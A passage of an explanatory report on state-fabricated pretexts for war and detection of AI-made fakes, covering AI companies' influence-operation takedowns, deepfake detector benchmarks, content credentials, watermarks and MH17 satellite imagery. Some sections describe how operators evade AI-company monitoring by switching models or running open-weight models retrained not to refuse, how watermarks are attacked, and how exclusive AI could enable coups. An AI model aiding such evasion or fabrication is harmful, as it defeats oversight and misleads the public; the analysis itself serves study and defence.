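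People also don't decide independently whether to talk. Fear of the same police force can keep all of them silent for decades, until it falls and they are all free to talk. If everyone is waiting for the same event, someone is only slightly more likely to talk before it happens when there are 50 insiders than when there are five. The worked example would then exaggerate how much secrecy a government gains by using fewer people.

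Grimes explicitly leaves out discovery by outsiders, which is a serious omission for wars because defeat, captured archives and foreign intelligence can expose a fabrication even if every participant stays loyal. Of the eleven exposed pretexts compared earlier, only Suez was first conclusively proved by insiders who spoke voluntarily. The number of insiders still matters after a defeat, because prosecutors need someone to question. Naujocks told the Nuremberg prosecutors about orders from Heydrich, who was dead by then and could not confirm or deny them. If a program had produced the evidence at Gleiwitz, the prosecutors would have needed its records or the person who ran it.

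A leak may also fail to expose anything. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before the FBI scandal became public, and people had raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s. Someone who leaks a recording today can expect the accused to call it AI-generated, so it is now less realistic to assume that one leak is enough.

Even under the model's assumptions, insiders rarely speak soon enough to stop a war. If each of 50 people has a 1 per cent chance per year of exposing the pretext, the chance of exposure in the first month is about 3 per cent. With five people it is 0.4 per cent. Having fewer insiders would mainly make it harder to establish afterwards who was responsible.

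### What AI companies can see

Someone who uses a commercial chatbot for covert work sends their prompts to the company that runs it. The company can store the prompts with account details and investigate if it suspects abuse. So it can learn things that a fabricator would otherwise tell only colleagues.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes Russian operators who fabricated evidence as well as propaganda. They used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, describes two of the operation's audio fakes. In one, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In the other,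 which appeared during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it.

The operators gave themselves away mostly through their own reports. They used ChatGPT mainly to write to their superiors, including about a research institute in Latin America called the Social Research Center. The reports discussed wages, hiring and firing, so OpenAI concluded that the Russians were running the institute. Its local employees apparently did their research in good faith. They did not know about the Russian role and so could not have exposed it, which means that in Grimes's terms they added nothing to *N*. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the operators had used AI to do less work, "but in this case it helped get them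 caught" (NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026)).

One scheme in these reports resembled a staged provocation. The operators said they had posed as the education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported such an event at one school. After a Polish report about the event, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. According to NPR, OpenAI called the operation the widest-reaching it had found because of this public reaction.

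The event was real and the teachers were sincere, so a video of it would have passed every test for AI-generated footage. Only the email and the operators' reports showed that Russians had arranged it. Such evidence is valuable because the open-source investigators of 2022 could show that videos were false but not who had ordered them. OpenAI published its findings about five months after the operation's activities in Lima and Bolivia. That is much sooner than most insiders have spoken, but too late to stop a quick military response.

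Like many reports to a boss, the operators' reports overstate their success. The Russians claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI could not name the agency responsible, but it found an unusual interest in Politology, a reported successor to the influence operations of the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force.

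Even slight use of a chatbot can reveal a much larger operation. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts that had generated little more than social media posts promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts in Israel. Investigators followed the posts to the institute's website and checked 36 articles linked to its experts. Of these, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some with the wrong author's name. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt, a former director of the US government's centre on foreign influence, writes that Meta then used information from OpenAI to remove related activity from Facebook and Instagram. She argues that AI companies should publish such findings regularly because they see activity that governments and social media platforms may miss.

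Like OpenAI, Anthropic has found state users. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists state propaganda institutions among those the company caught between December 2025 and August 2026. But these reports cover only the users a company noticed and chose to write about, so they cannot show what share of covert operations gets caught. The influence operations that OpenAI described in August and October came from Russia and Iran, both adversaries of the United States. An American company would face a harder decision if its records implicated its own government.

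A single company may also see only part of a plan. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that operators often planned with ChatGPT and carried out the work with other models. One Russian user asked ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed to be for another company's video generator. OpenAI would have known what the user wanted to show, and the other company would have had the video.

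### What happens when a model refuses

In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon afterwards became prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI searched for a hashtag named in the report and found it on several platforms, in posts that hardly anyone had seen (OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026)).

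The refusal did not prevent the campaign, and OpenAI would not have learned that it had started if the user had not returned. A soldier who refuses an order can tell a journalist or a court about it years later, but a model's refusal can help investigators only if the company keeps the record and somebody reads it.

The same user's reports also described plain-clothes officers putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then circulating photographs of them as if members of the public were responsible. They described forged American county court papers and an attempt to spread false news of the dissident Jie Lijian's death, using a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone. Voice of America had reported the death hoax in 2023, and the user's reports supplied evidence of who was behind it. OpenAI could match some of these claims to material online but could not confirm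 others, especially those about actions on the street.

### Models on a state's own computers

All of this evidence existed because somebody sent it to a company. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and when a ministry runs one on its own computers, the developer does not receive the prompts and has no account to suspend. The ministry decides whether to keep logs, and it can retrain the model not to refuse. A state that trains its own model has the same control.

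The Chinese user's reports suggest that some covert operators already work this way. The reports described at least 300 people working on influence operations in one province, and said that teams there had tried the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this. It also found that other operators, probably in China, were still using ChatGPT months later and uploading reports on their own work. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI says it could not tell why these operators had chosen an American model.

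Convenience is one likely reason. Much of what these operators produced was routine, and few of their posts found an audience. People preparing a pretext for war would have more to lose and probably take more care, so catching careless operators is weak evidence that the companies would catch a war plot. Even a private system might not stay secret, because it needs administrators, who may become insiders themselves, and any logs it keeps are government files that an invading army or a later government could open.

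### Staff who might refuse

In a broader argument about software replacing staff, *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes in its summary that even dictators depend on other people, including soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. The paper warns that a small group could gain enough power to seize control of a state by using AI systems to which it had exclusive access. These systems would be better than the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which concerns AI that companies use internally before public release, adds that a traditional coup takes many conspirators, while such AI could let a few people act with far less risk of detection.

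When a government fabricates a pretext for war, each person it replaces with AI is one fewer who could leak the plan or refuse to take part. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that a human weapons operator may reject an unethical order, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI could allow for this kind of disobedience at all. When time is short, refusal matters more than leaking because it can stop a fabrication before the public hears of it. The possibility of refusal can also deter a leader who would have to put the plan to officers he does not fully trust.

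The best reply to the coup argument is that a coup depends mainly on obedience, while a pretext has to be believed. A leader has to persuade soldiers, legislators and allies, many of whom can check for themselves what happened. If AI replaced so many of them that he no longer needed their consent, he would have much less need for a pretext, at least at home. The argument therefore applies better to a fully automated army than to a government that still has to persuade a parliament and mobilise thousands of troops.

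This reply is incomplete, because faking footage takes far less capable AI than running an army. A government can already fake footage with a handful of people, but it still needs many people to run an army. As long as that is true, it has a reason to fabricate an attack and fewer insiders who could expose it. The people it must persuade can still refuse, but only if they discover the deception in time from outside the plot.

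Davidson and colleagues propose ways to restore the lost resistance. AI developers could make and enforce rules against misuse and audit their systems for hidden loyalties. Governments could buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, so that one official could not quietly change the rules for every system at once. These measures would be most useful in a state where courts or legislators can enforce them against the leader. Legal protection for whistleblowers has a similar limit, and it also only helps if someone still knows enough to blow the whistle.

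## Can AI-made documents, recordings and images still be proved false?

Checkers can still prove many AI-made fakes false, but rarely from the file alone. AI removes many of the mistakes that used to give forgeries away, and detectors miss most recent fakes when users set them to avoid flagging genuine footage. Checkers therefore depend more on comparing an item with evidence the fabricator does not control, such as an office's register or a second photographer's pictures of the same scene.

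### What would AI have changed about the Niger papers?

A forged document can contain errors, and it can also conflict with facts recorded elsewhere. The Niger uranium papers had both problems, so they are a useful test of how much AI would help a forger.

The IAEA's internet search exposed the forgery because the forger had got names, dates and laws wrong. One document mentioned "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. A current language model can correct a weekday, name the foreign minister of a given year and write fluent official French. A forger using one might have avoided every error that the search could find.

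The inspectors' other test was to compare the documents with genuine letters from Niger's government. AI helps a forger less against this test, because a forger who has no genuine letters to copy has to guess what they look like.

Other checks, such as asking who supplied a document, do not depend on how good the forgery is. An American intelligence official told CNN (2003) that when the United States passed the Niger papers to the IAEA, it said it did not know where they came from. The official also said the United States had passed them on within days of receiving them, which is hard to reconcile with their arrival at the embassy in Rome four months earlier. A document with an unknown history may still be genuine, but a checker has no earlier holder to question.

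A second check is whether the issuing office has a record of the document. A ministry that sends a letter normally registers it and keeps a copy. According to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, Niger's government denied the alleged deal when the agency asked about it, but it might also have denied a real deal. A register with no entry for the letter and no missing entries would have been better evidence. It seems the government had not even seen the papers until a reporter from The Independent brought copies from an internet café. Two officials told the newspaper this, and one of them scoffed at the errors.

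A contract can also be checked against other copies, since each party should hold one. Israel's copy of the Sèvres protocol survived, for example, even though Britain destroyed its own. Copies support each other only if they come from separate sources, and the Niger papers and the text that the CIA had circulated earlier did not.

Finally, a checker can ask whether anyone acted on the document. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) says State Department analysts doubted that Niger could carry out the sale because such a large shipment would be very hard to hide. AI can write a contract for 500 tons of uranium, but it cannot make the shipment happen. This check is much weaker for a document about the future, such as an order for an attack next month.

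The best records for disproving a forgery are often those of a third party. If a forged order supposedly comes from an enemy's general staff, the enemy controls the register that could disprove it, and few people will accept the enemy's word. In the Niger case, the French-led mining consortium had less reason than Iraq or Niger to hide a sale.

Better forgeries would therefore probably have delayed the inspectors. If they had needed to rely on registers and shipping records from the start, ElBaradei might have had nothing to announce before the war.

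Even crude errors expose a forgery only if someone is willing to look for them. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview for the American government laboratory PNNL, the IAEA's Jacques Baute says it troubled him that the Niger papers had already passed through so many hands in national governments. He attributes this to analysts shaping their work to please their superiors. The Senate committee's *Niger Conclusions* partly supports him. It found that CIA and DIA analysts missed obvious problems even after a State Department colleague had warned them, although it does not say why. If a forgery had no obvious errors, such analysts would have a better excuse for missing it.

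Investigators can test a leaked recording in a similar way. If two generals supposedly plotted by phone, the phone company should have a record of the call. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) notes that the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, an international court, made extensive use of such records. Call records can show that two phones were connected but not what anyone said, so they are better for disproving an invented call than for confirming the words of a real one.

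### How detectors work

Developers train most detectors on large collections of items labelled real or generated, and the software learns which statistical patterns separate the two groups. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds of evidence that video detectors use. Some detectors measure faint pixel patterns that a generator leaves when it enlarges a picture or removes noise from it. Others measure how a scene changes from frame to frame, since generated motion can differ subtly from filmed motion. A newer group uses vision-language models, which can describe a scene in words and judge whether it is plausible.

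A detector gives each item a score, and its maker or user chooses the threshold above which an item counts as fake. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine items. A claim that a detector is "95 per cent accurate" therefore means little without the share of fakes it catches and the share of genuine items it wrongly flags.

The faint pixel patterns that a generator leaves in a video rarely reach viewers. When somebody posts a video, the platform compresses it by discarding detail that people hardly notice, including those patterns. Each repost can remove more. Compression affects photographs too, and *LITE* (2026), a paper on detecting faked faces, cites research in which detection performance fell markedly after social media compression.

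### How well they do on recent fakes

Liu and colleagues built a test of 10,000 videos, about 70 per cent of them wholly or partly AI-made. More than half of the source footage showed crime, disasters, surveillance or war. The researchers compressed every video using settings measured from real uploads to six platforms, including WhatsApp, TikTok and X, then ran 18 detectors on them. Detectors had scored above 97 per cent on older benchmarks, but none caught more than 15 per cent of the fakes in this test when limited to wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the real videos.

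To find out why, they compared results before and after compression using AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table also includes two detectors from *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), tested on clips of one person speaking to an audience, a camera or an interviewer.

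| Detector | Tested by | AUC on an earlier benchmark | AUC on the new fakes | AUC after simulated reposting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | Liu and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.93 | About 0.5 |
| Skyra-RL | Liu and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.63 | About 0.57 |
| D3 | Liu and colleagues | About 0.69 | About 0.69 | About 0.69 |
| DFD-FCG | Shykula and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.50 | Not tested |
| PwTF-DVD | Shykula and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.63 | Not tested |

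The detector WaveRep reads pixel patterns, and it recognised the new fakes well until compression erased those patterns. Skyra-RL, which uses a vision-language model, lost more accuracy when the fakes changed than when the researchers compressed them. D3, which measures motion, was equally mediocre under all these conditions.

One of the better vision-language detectors caught only about a third as many fakes in scenes of war, crime and disaster as in other videos. Liu and colleagues suggest that poor picture quality and chaotic movement make a fake look like genuine footage of such events. Detectors also mistook real videos for fakes. D3's false alarm rate rose by 39 percentage points when a phone camera kept refocusing or produced grainy pictures in low light.

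These results are a good guide to the effects of compression, but they don't measure how many fakes a newsroom would catch in a war, because the researchers made the fakes themselves and simulated the reposting. A newsroom can also ask whoever filmed a clip for the original file, which may still contain the traces.

The DF26 clips came from seven generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and the Chinese system Kling 3.0. Shykula and colleagues compared nine detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The detectors may therefore have failed more because their training was outdated than because of any limit on detection. But anyone checking a video faces the same difficulty if its generator is newer than the detector.

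People did little better. In the DF26 study, viewers correctly identified 52.6 per cent of the fakes and 76 per cent of the real clips. Liu and colleagues showed 22 clips to 212 students and 13 AI specialists, who were right 54.7 per cent of the time. They would have scored almost the same by calling every clip fake, and the specialists did no better than the students.

Neither study included sound, so their results don't cover cloned voices. An earlier collection, Deepfake-Eval-2024, included audio, along with images and video that had circulated on social media. Freely available detectors lost roughly half their AUC on it, and no commercial system reached 90 per cent accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). Voice generators and some detectors have improved since those tests, so the figures are out of date.

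High scores on older benchmarks can also mislead. If all the real videos in a collection have one frame rate and all the fakes another, a detector can score well by learning the frame rate. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites research that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to such shortcuts.

### When tools disagree about real photographs

In spring 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, gave five detection tools 15 authentic photographs connected with the Iran war. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports that 13 per cent of the tools' verdicts called a photograph AI-generated. ScamAI was wrong about six of the 15, while Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes.

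NewsGuard then used AI to change what each photograph showed, for example by adding smoke to a nuclear site. Sightengine, which had not flagged any real photographs as AI-generated, detected only five of these 15 fakes. AI or Not, which had wrongly flagged one real photograph, detected all 15. But it also labelled as AI-generated 87 per cent of a third set, in which NewsGuard had used AI only to improve the lighting and blur the background. AI had altered those files but the events in them were real, so whether the label was an error depends on what a user wants to know.

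At least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 pictures. The percentages are rough because the sample was so small, and NewsGuard used each company's free or cheapest version. Still, anyone who wants to discredit a photograph can try several tools and publish the result that suits them.

After rumours that an Iranian missile had killed Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, he posted a video of himself in a café. The detection tool Hive rated it 96.9 per cent likely to be AI-generated, and people who believed the rumour shared that figure. Other tools gave the opposite result, according to Oman Observer's *What's real anymore?*. Blachez and colleagues think a filter or light edit had blurred the background and caused Hive's error. Comparisons with other pictures of the same café confirmed that the video was authentic.

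Some people fake the results of AI detection to discredit real images. Erfan Kouchari, a photographer for an Iranian state-affiliated agency, took pictures of victims after a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March 2026. A user on X published coloured "heatmaps" that supposedly showed AI had made the pictures. Two specialists consulted for *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) said the heatmaps did not look like real forensic output, and one thought AI had generated them. Kouchari posted his original and edited versions side by side, but expected that this would not convince his accusers. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had documented the same scene seconds later from another position, which was better evidence that Kouchari's pictures were real.

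Genuine forensic methods can be just as misleading when they are misused. A few days later another account analysed compression patterns in a New York Times photograph of a crowd in Tehran and declared it fabricated. The account had used a screenshot of an Instagram post, so the result did not apply to the original photograph. Its thread had more than 600,000 views.

### Asking a chatbot

Many people now ask a general-purpose chatbot whether a picture is real. In June 2025, NPR (2025) showed ChatGPT and Gemini an image supposedly from the war between Israel and Iran. Both correctly answered that it was not from that war, but attributed it to the wrong military operations. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), a study of the chatbot built into X, includes the case of an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport with more than 6.8 million views.

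Chatbots' mistakes about real pictures can lead to accusations against the publishers. Internet users accused the French newspaper Libération of manipulation after Grok misidentified a photograph from Gaza that the paper had published, according to AFP's *Grok, is that Gaza?*. The French chatbot Le Chat misidentified a photograph of a Gazan girl as being from Yemen, even though its training had included AFP's articles. Gemini misidentified the photograph of the graves at Minab as a burial site in Turkey after the 2023 earthquake.

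Chatbots do not always give the right answer even after a fact check has been published. Full Fact repeated its questions to several chatbots after publishing fact checks on the same subjects. Some then answered correctly, but two Gemini models were still wrong about AI-made pictures of the Earth. Newer models may well do better. A chatbot can be useful for finding an earlier copy of a picture, because the user can open the link and look, but a verdict alone gives the user nothing to check.

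### Why most flagged items can be real

Suppose 5 per cent of the items reaching a newsroom are fake, and a detector is right 90 per cent of the time on both fakes and real items. Of every 1,000 items, 50 are fake and 950 are real. The detector flags 45 of the fakes and wrongly flags 95 of the real items. Only 45 of the 140 flagged items, or about 32 per cent, are fake, so someone who publicly denounced every flagged item would be wrong about two times in three.

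Bayes' theorem gives the same result. Let *P* be the share of fakes before the test, and let *Λ*, the likelihood ratio, be the detector's success rate on fakes divided by its false alarm rate. Here *Λ* is 90/10, or 9. The chance that a flagged item is fake is then:

*ΛP* / (*ΛP* + 1 − *P*) = (9 × 0.05) / (9 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 0.32

If a second detector with the same accuracy also flags the item, *Λ* becomes 81 and the chance rises to 81 per cent. But this assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If heavy compression causes errors in both, the second result adds little.

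A negative result can be equally weak. In the test by Liu and colleagues, WaveRep caught 14 per cent of the fakes when it flagged 1 per cent of real videos. Among the same 1,000 items, it would miss 43 of the 50 fakes. An item it did not flag would still have a 4.4 per cent chance of being fake, down from 5 per cent before the check.

The initial estimate of how likely a video is to be fake matters as much as the detector's accuracy. A video that a government produces on the eve of an invasion warrants more suspicion than a random item from a newsroom's inbox. If a checker already thinks there is an even chance that it is fake, a flag from the 90 per cent detector raises that chance to 90 per cent.

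*Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) suggests that a commander should be at least 95 per cent sure an item is authentic before using it to justify a strike in a populated area. If 5 per cent of all items are fake, an average item meets that standard before anyone has examined it. Such a rule can work only if the starting estimate of an item's authenticity reflects who supplied it and what they stood to gain.

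### How content credentials work

Content credentials avoid the question of whether a picture looks generated. They record where it came from, in a way that others can check:

1. The camera takes a picture and calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file.
2. It puts the hash into a record called a manifest, along with details such as the time and the device.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate links the key to the signer, such as the camera's manufacturer.
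4. If somebody edits the picture in compatible software, the program adds its own signed entry describing the change.
5. A checker's software calculates the hash again, compares it with the manifest, and confirms that the certificate traces back to an organisation on a trusted list.

If everything matches, someone with that key signed this exact file. Forging the signature without the key is not practical with current computers. A newspaper could use the record to show exactly what it had changed in a photograph, which would have been useful to Kouchari.

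A valid signature does not prove that the caption is true. Dashti notes that a credential cannot show that the event happened as described, that the camera was trustworthy or that the picture includes the necessary context. A camera that signs its images, pointed at the burnt car in the Donbas, would have produced a valid record of bodies from a mortuary. Credentials would have hindered the makers of the chlorine-plant video more, because they could not have added the Finnish explosions without either recording the edit or breaking the signature. But they could have published the video without credentials, as almost everyone did in 2022.

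It also matters who signs. A defence ministry's signature on a video shows that the ministry issued it, so the ministry cannot later disown it, but the signature is not evidence that the ministry is telling the truth.

Courts already use hashes and custody records to show that nobody has changed a file since an investigator collected it. As Dashti notes, they do not show that the file was authentic when someone first created or uploaded it. A wholly synthetic video can have a perfect custody record from the day it reached the police.

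### How watermarks work

Some AI developers build a watermark, a hidden signal in the picture or sound itself, into everything their generator makes. One method, Tree-Ring, places a circular pattern in the random noise that a diffusion model starts from. To test a picture, software runs the process backwards to estimate the original noise, then looks for the pattern. Another method, Stable Signature, trains the last stage of the generator to put the same code into every output.

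A watermark can provide strong evidence that an item came from a particular generator, which a detector seldom can. Its designers can set the test for the mark so that it almost never finds one by chance. A watermark in a supposed photograph of an attack would be good reason to suspect fabrication, though a small AI edit to a real picture could also leave one.

The absence of a mark is much weaker evidence than its presence, because a state that runs its own model has no reason to add one. Watermarks survive ordinary editing better than metadata does, but Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva cite research in which attackers with moderate resources pushed detection rates below 50 per cent.

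### Who uses credentials, and what a missing one means

In 2023, Leica released the first camera that digitally signs pictures as it takes them, and Sony, Nikon and Canon later added the feature to some professional models. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, sign every photograph taken with their built-in camera app. In September 2025, Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer discovered that one of its cameras could sign pictures it should not, so trusting even a genuine signature requires trusting the device that made it.

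News organisations have moved more slowly. In 2024 the BBC began attaching credentials to some of the footage it had verified. In March 2026 anlen and Alimardani wrote that adoption "remains limited" and proposed basic requirements for photo agencies, which suggests that agencies did not generally require credentials. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of AI generators to mark their output, may spread the technology further, but it does not require witnesses to have cameras that sign their images.

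Even a signed picture can lose its record on the way to the public. When a social media platform compresses a picture, the new file no longer matches the hash, and the platform may also delete the manifest. A screenshot has the same effect. One remedy is to combine the two technologies by hiding a watermark in the picture that leads a checker to a stored copy of the manifest. This works only if the signer added the watermark and the platform or the checker looks for it.

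A missing credential is therefore not evidence that an item is fake. Most people who film an air strike use whatever phone they have and send the video through an app that strips its metadata. Dashti argues that the International Criminal Court should not reject conflict evidence for lacking a credential. He would also require anyone who calls an item AI-generated to give a specific reason before the court orders a closer examination, but he would not make an accused person prove that it is fake. Nobody can impose that requirement outside a court, and a government whose own cameras sign their footage could dismiss videos from the people it has bombed because they lack credentials.

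## Which physical traces of an attack can AI not supply?

AI can generate a video of an explosion, but it cannot produce the crater, the injured people or the seismic waves. Such traces are most useful when someone other than the accusing government records them. That government may control the wreckage, the bodies and reporters' access to witnesses, but it seldom controls foreign seismic stations or every satellite that passes overhead.

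### Who records each trace

| Trace | Who records it | How soon outsiders can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Debris | Whoever holds the ground, and residents with phones | Photographs within hours, laboratory tests after weeks or months |
| Craters and burnt buildings | Residents and imaging satellites | Usually a day or two, if the sky is clear and the satellite operator releases the image |
| Deaths and injuries | Hospitals, mortuaries, cemeteries and families | Names and funerals within days, hospital records often only after an inquiry |
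| Tremors and very low sound | Seismic stations and infrasound sensors | Minutes to days |
| The path of a missile or aircraft | Mostly military radar | Only if a government releases the track |
| Heat | Fire-mapping satellites and military early-warning satellites | About three hours for public fire maps, while military data usually stays secret |
| Noise, flashes and sirens | Anyone nearby | Minutes, if phones work |

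Seismic records are hard to forge because several stations record the same event. The fastest waves travel through the Earth's crust at roughly 6 km a second, so a station 60 km from a blast registers it after about 10 seconds and one 120 km away after about 20. Seismologists use these differences to work out where and when the blast happened. A program could generate a plausible signal for one station, but the other stations would have no matching signal in their archives.

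Scandinavian seismic stations recorded the explosions that damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines in the Baltic on 26 September 2022, and Swedish seismologists said the next day that they were blasts. The Norwegian research institute NORSAR later used sensors near Malyn, in northern Ukraine, to identify more than a thousand explosions from the first months of Russia's invasion. These explosions were easier to detect because the pipeline charges were large and the Malyn sensors were close to the fighting. Seismic sensors would probably not detect a few mortar shells landing on a border post.

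Satellite fire maps have similar limits. NASA's sharpest widely used maps divide the ground into squares about 375 metres wide, and the satellites pass over most places only a few times a day. The satellites can detect a burning fuel depot but can miss a short firefight, and they also record burning fields and gas flares.

Debris can identify a weapon without showing who fired it. On 17 July 2014 a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (MH17) over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that the missile was a Buk, a type of surface-to-air missile that both Russia and Ukraine had. Separatists held the crash site and there was fighting nearby, so Dutch investigators could not start recovering the wreckage until November.

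### What silence is worth

If an attack should have left traces and nobody can find any, the claim becomes less likely. As with detectors, a likelihood ratio measures by how much. Here it is the probability of silence if the attack happened, divided by the probability of silence if it did not:

*R* = *P*(silence | attack) / *P*(silence | no attack)

The new odds of an attack are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio *R*. An *R* near 0 is strong evidence against the attack, and an *R* of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

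Suppose a government claims that a missile hit the edge of a town last night, and a reporter gives the claim a 50 per cent chance of being true. The reporter telephones a resident, who says they noticed nothing. If residents have a 60 per cent chance of noticing a real strike and saying so, the chance of this answer after a strike is 40 per cent. Without a strike, it is 98 per cent, because 2 per cent of people would mistake some other noise for a missile. *R* is 0.40/0.98, or 0.41, and the chance that the strike happened falls from 50 to 29 per cent.

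If four more residents independently give the same answer, the reporter can multiply by the same ratio again for each one. The result is about 0.011, which leaves a 1 per cent chance that the strike happened. The table compares this with less helpful conditions.

| Who was silent | Chance of silence after a strike | Chance of silence without one | *R* | Chance that the strike happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
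| One resident | 40% | 98% | 0.41 | 29% |
| Five unconnected residents | 1% | 90% | 0.011 | 1% |
| Five residents whom one cause may silence together | 21% | 92% | 0.23 | 18% |
| Five residents far from the site | 59% | 90% | 0.65 | 40% |
| Five residents under complete censorship | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

The third row assumes a 20 per cent chance that a power cut or a police order keeps all five people quiet, whether or not there was a strike. Their silence is then much weaker evidence than it seems. Phoning fifty more people would not solve the problem, because the same cause could silence any number of them, so *R* cannot fall below 0.2. The reporter would learn more from a fire map or a foreign seismic station, which a local police order cannot affect.

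In the fourth row, residents live so far away that each has only a 10 per cent chance of noticing and reporting a strike. Their silence is therefore weaker evidence that a government invented an attack if the attack supposedly happened in an empty border region rather than a city. Under complete censorship, residents would be silent whether or not the attack happened, so their silence would not be evidence either way.

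The calculation also depends on the exact claim. The silence at Valdai counted against a strike on the residence, but much less against one on a distant military site. A lack of evidence counts against an attack only if someone has looked for it, for instance by telephoning people in the town or photographing it by satellite.

Ordinary life can also leave a useful trace, as when the express crossed the damaged track at Mukden and arrived on time.

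### Russia's satellite pictures after MH17

Four days after the missile hit MH17, the Russian defence ministry showed six satellite pictures at a press conference. It used them to try to blame Ukraine for the deaths of 298 people, not as a pretext for starting a war. One picture, dated 14 July, showed a Buk launcher at a Ukrainian base north of Donetsk. In another, dated 17 July, the launcher was gone. A third supposedly showed two Ukrainian launchers in a field near the village of Zaroshchenske on the day of the crash.

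Ukraine's security service called the pictures fake on 30 July, but it was not a neutral judge. Bellingcat's *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defense* (2015) compared the pictures of the base with Google Earth images of the same place, a test that anyone could repeat. A parked vehicle was leaking fluid. The Google Earth images showed no visible pool beside it on 30 May and a large one by 19 June. The ministry's two pictures showed smaller pools, so they dated from between those days, at least four weeks before the crash. The vegetation around the base supported the same dates.

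Bellingcat's readers then paid for a picture of the base that the American company DigitalGlobe had taken at 11.08 a.m. on 17 July, within 36 minutes of the time on the Russian one. Bellingcat's *Comparison of Digital Globe 17 July Satellite Imagery* (2015) reports that the launcher was still in the yard. Other vehicles were in different positions than in the Russian pictures, and patches of worn grass had disappeared. The launcher may not have worked, since later photographs showed it damaged, with rust on its tracks.

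The ministry had already insisted to its critics that the images were "absolutely accurate in terms of the location and time". That makes an honest mistake, such as a clerk misdating a picture, much less likely, though officials sometimes defend mistakes too.

Investigators also looked for signs of editing, with less certain results. Bellingcat used error level analysis, which saves a picture again and looks for areas that lose more or less detail than the rest. Dill, Lewis and colleagues (2016), arms control researchers in California, repeated the work with more advanced software. They concluded that someone had almost certainly altered or added a cloud on the left of the 17 July picture, possibly to hide ground that would have revealed the date. The two launchers near Zaroshchenske resembled the labels added to the picture more than the surrounding field. Someone might have pasted them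 in, or only sharpened them.

In Consortium News' *‘Fraud’ Alleged in NYT’s MH-17 Report* (2016), image analyst Neal Krawetz calls the work of Dill and colleagues amateurish and deceptive. The article also notes that Western intelligence had confirmed that Ukraine had anti-aircraft missiles in the region. Krawetz's objection is a reason not to rely on the editing analysis alone, since the ministry had released only small, compressed slides. Neither objection explains how a launcher could be absent from a yard where another company's satellite photographed it within the same hour.

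The picture of the field also had to be consistent with satellite orbits and the situation on the ground. SatTrackCam (2016), a blog about satellite orbits, examined whether a Russian satellite could have taken it. According to a passage quoted in the comments under the article by Dill and colleagues, any satellite in position would have photographed the field at a slant from the west, which did not seem to match the angle of the launchers. DFRLab's *Lie in the Sky* (2016) reports that separatists held the field at the time and that local people denied seeing any Buk there.

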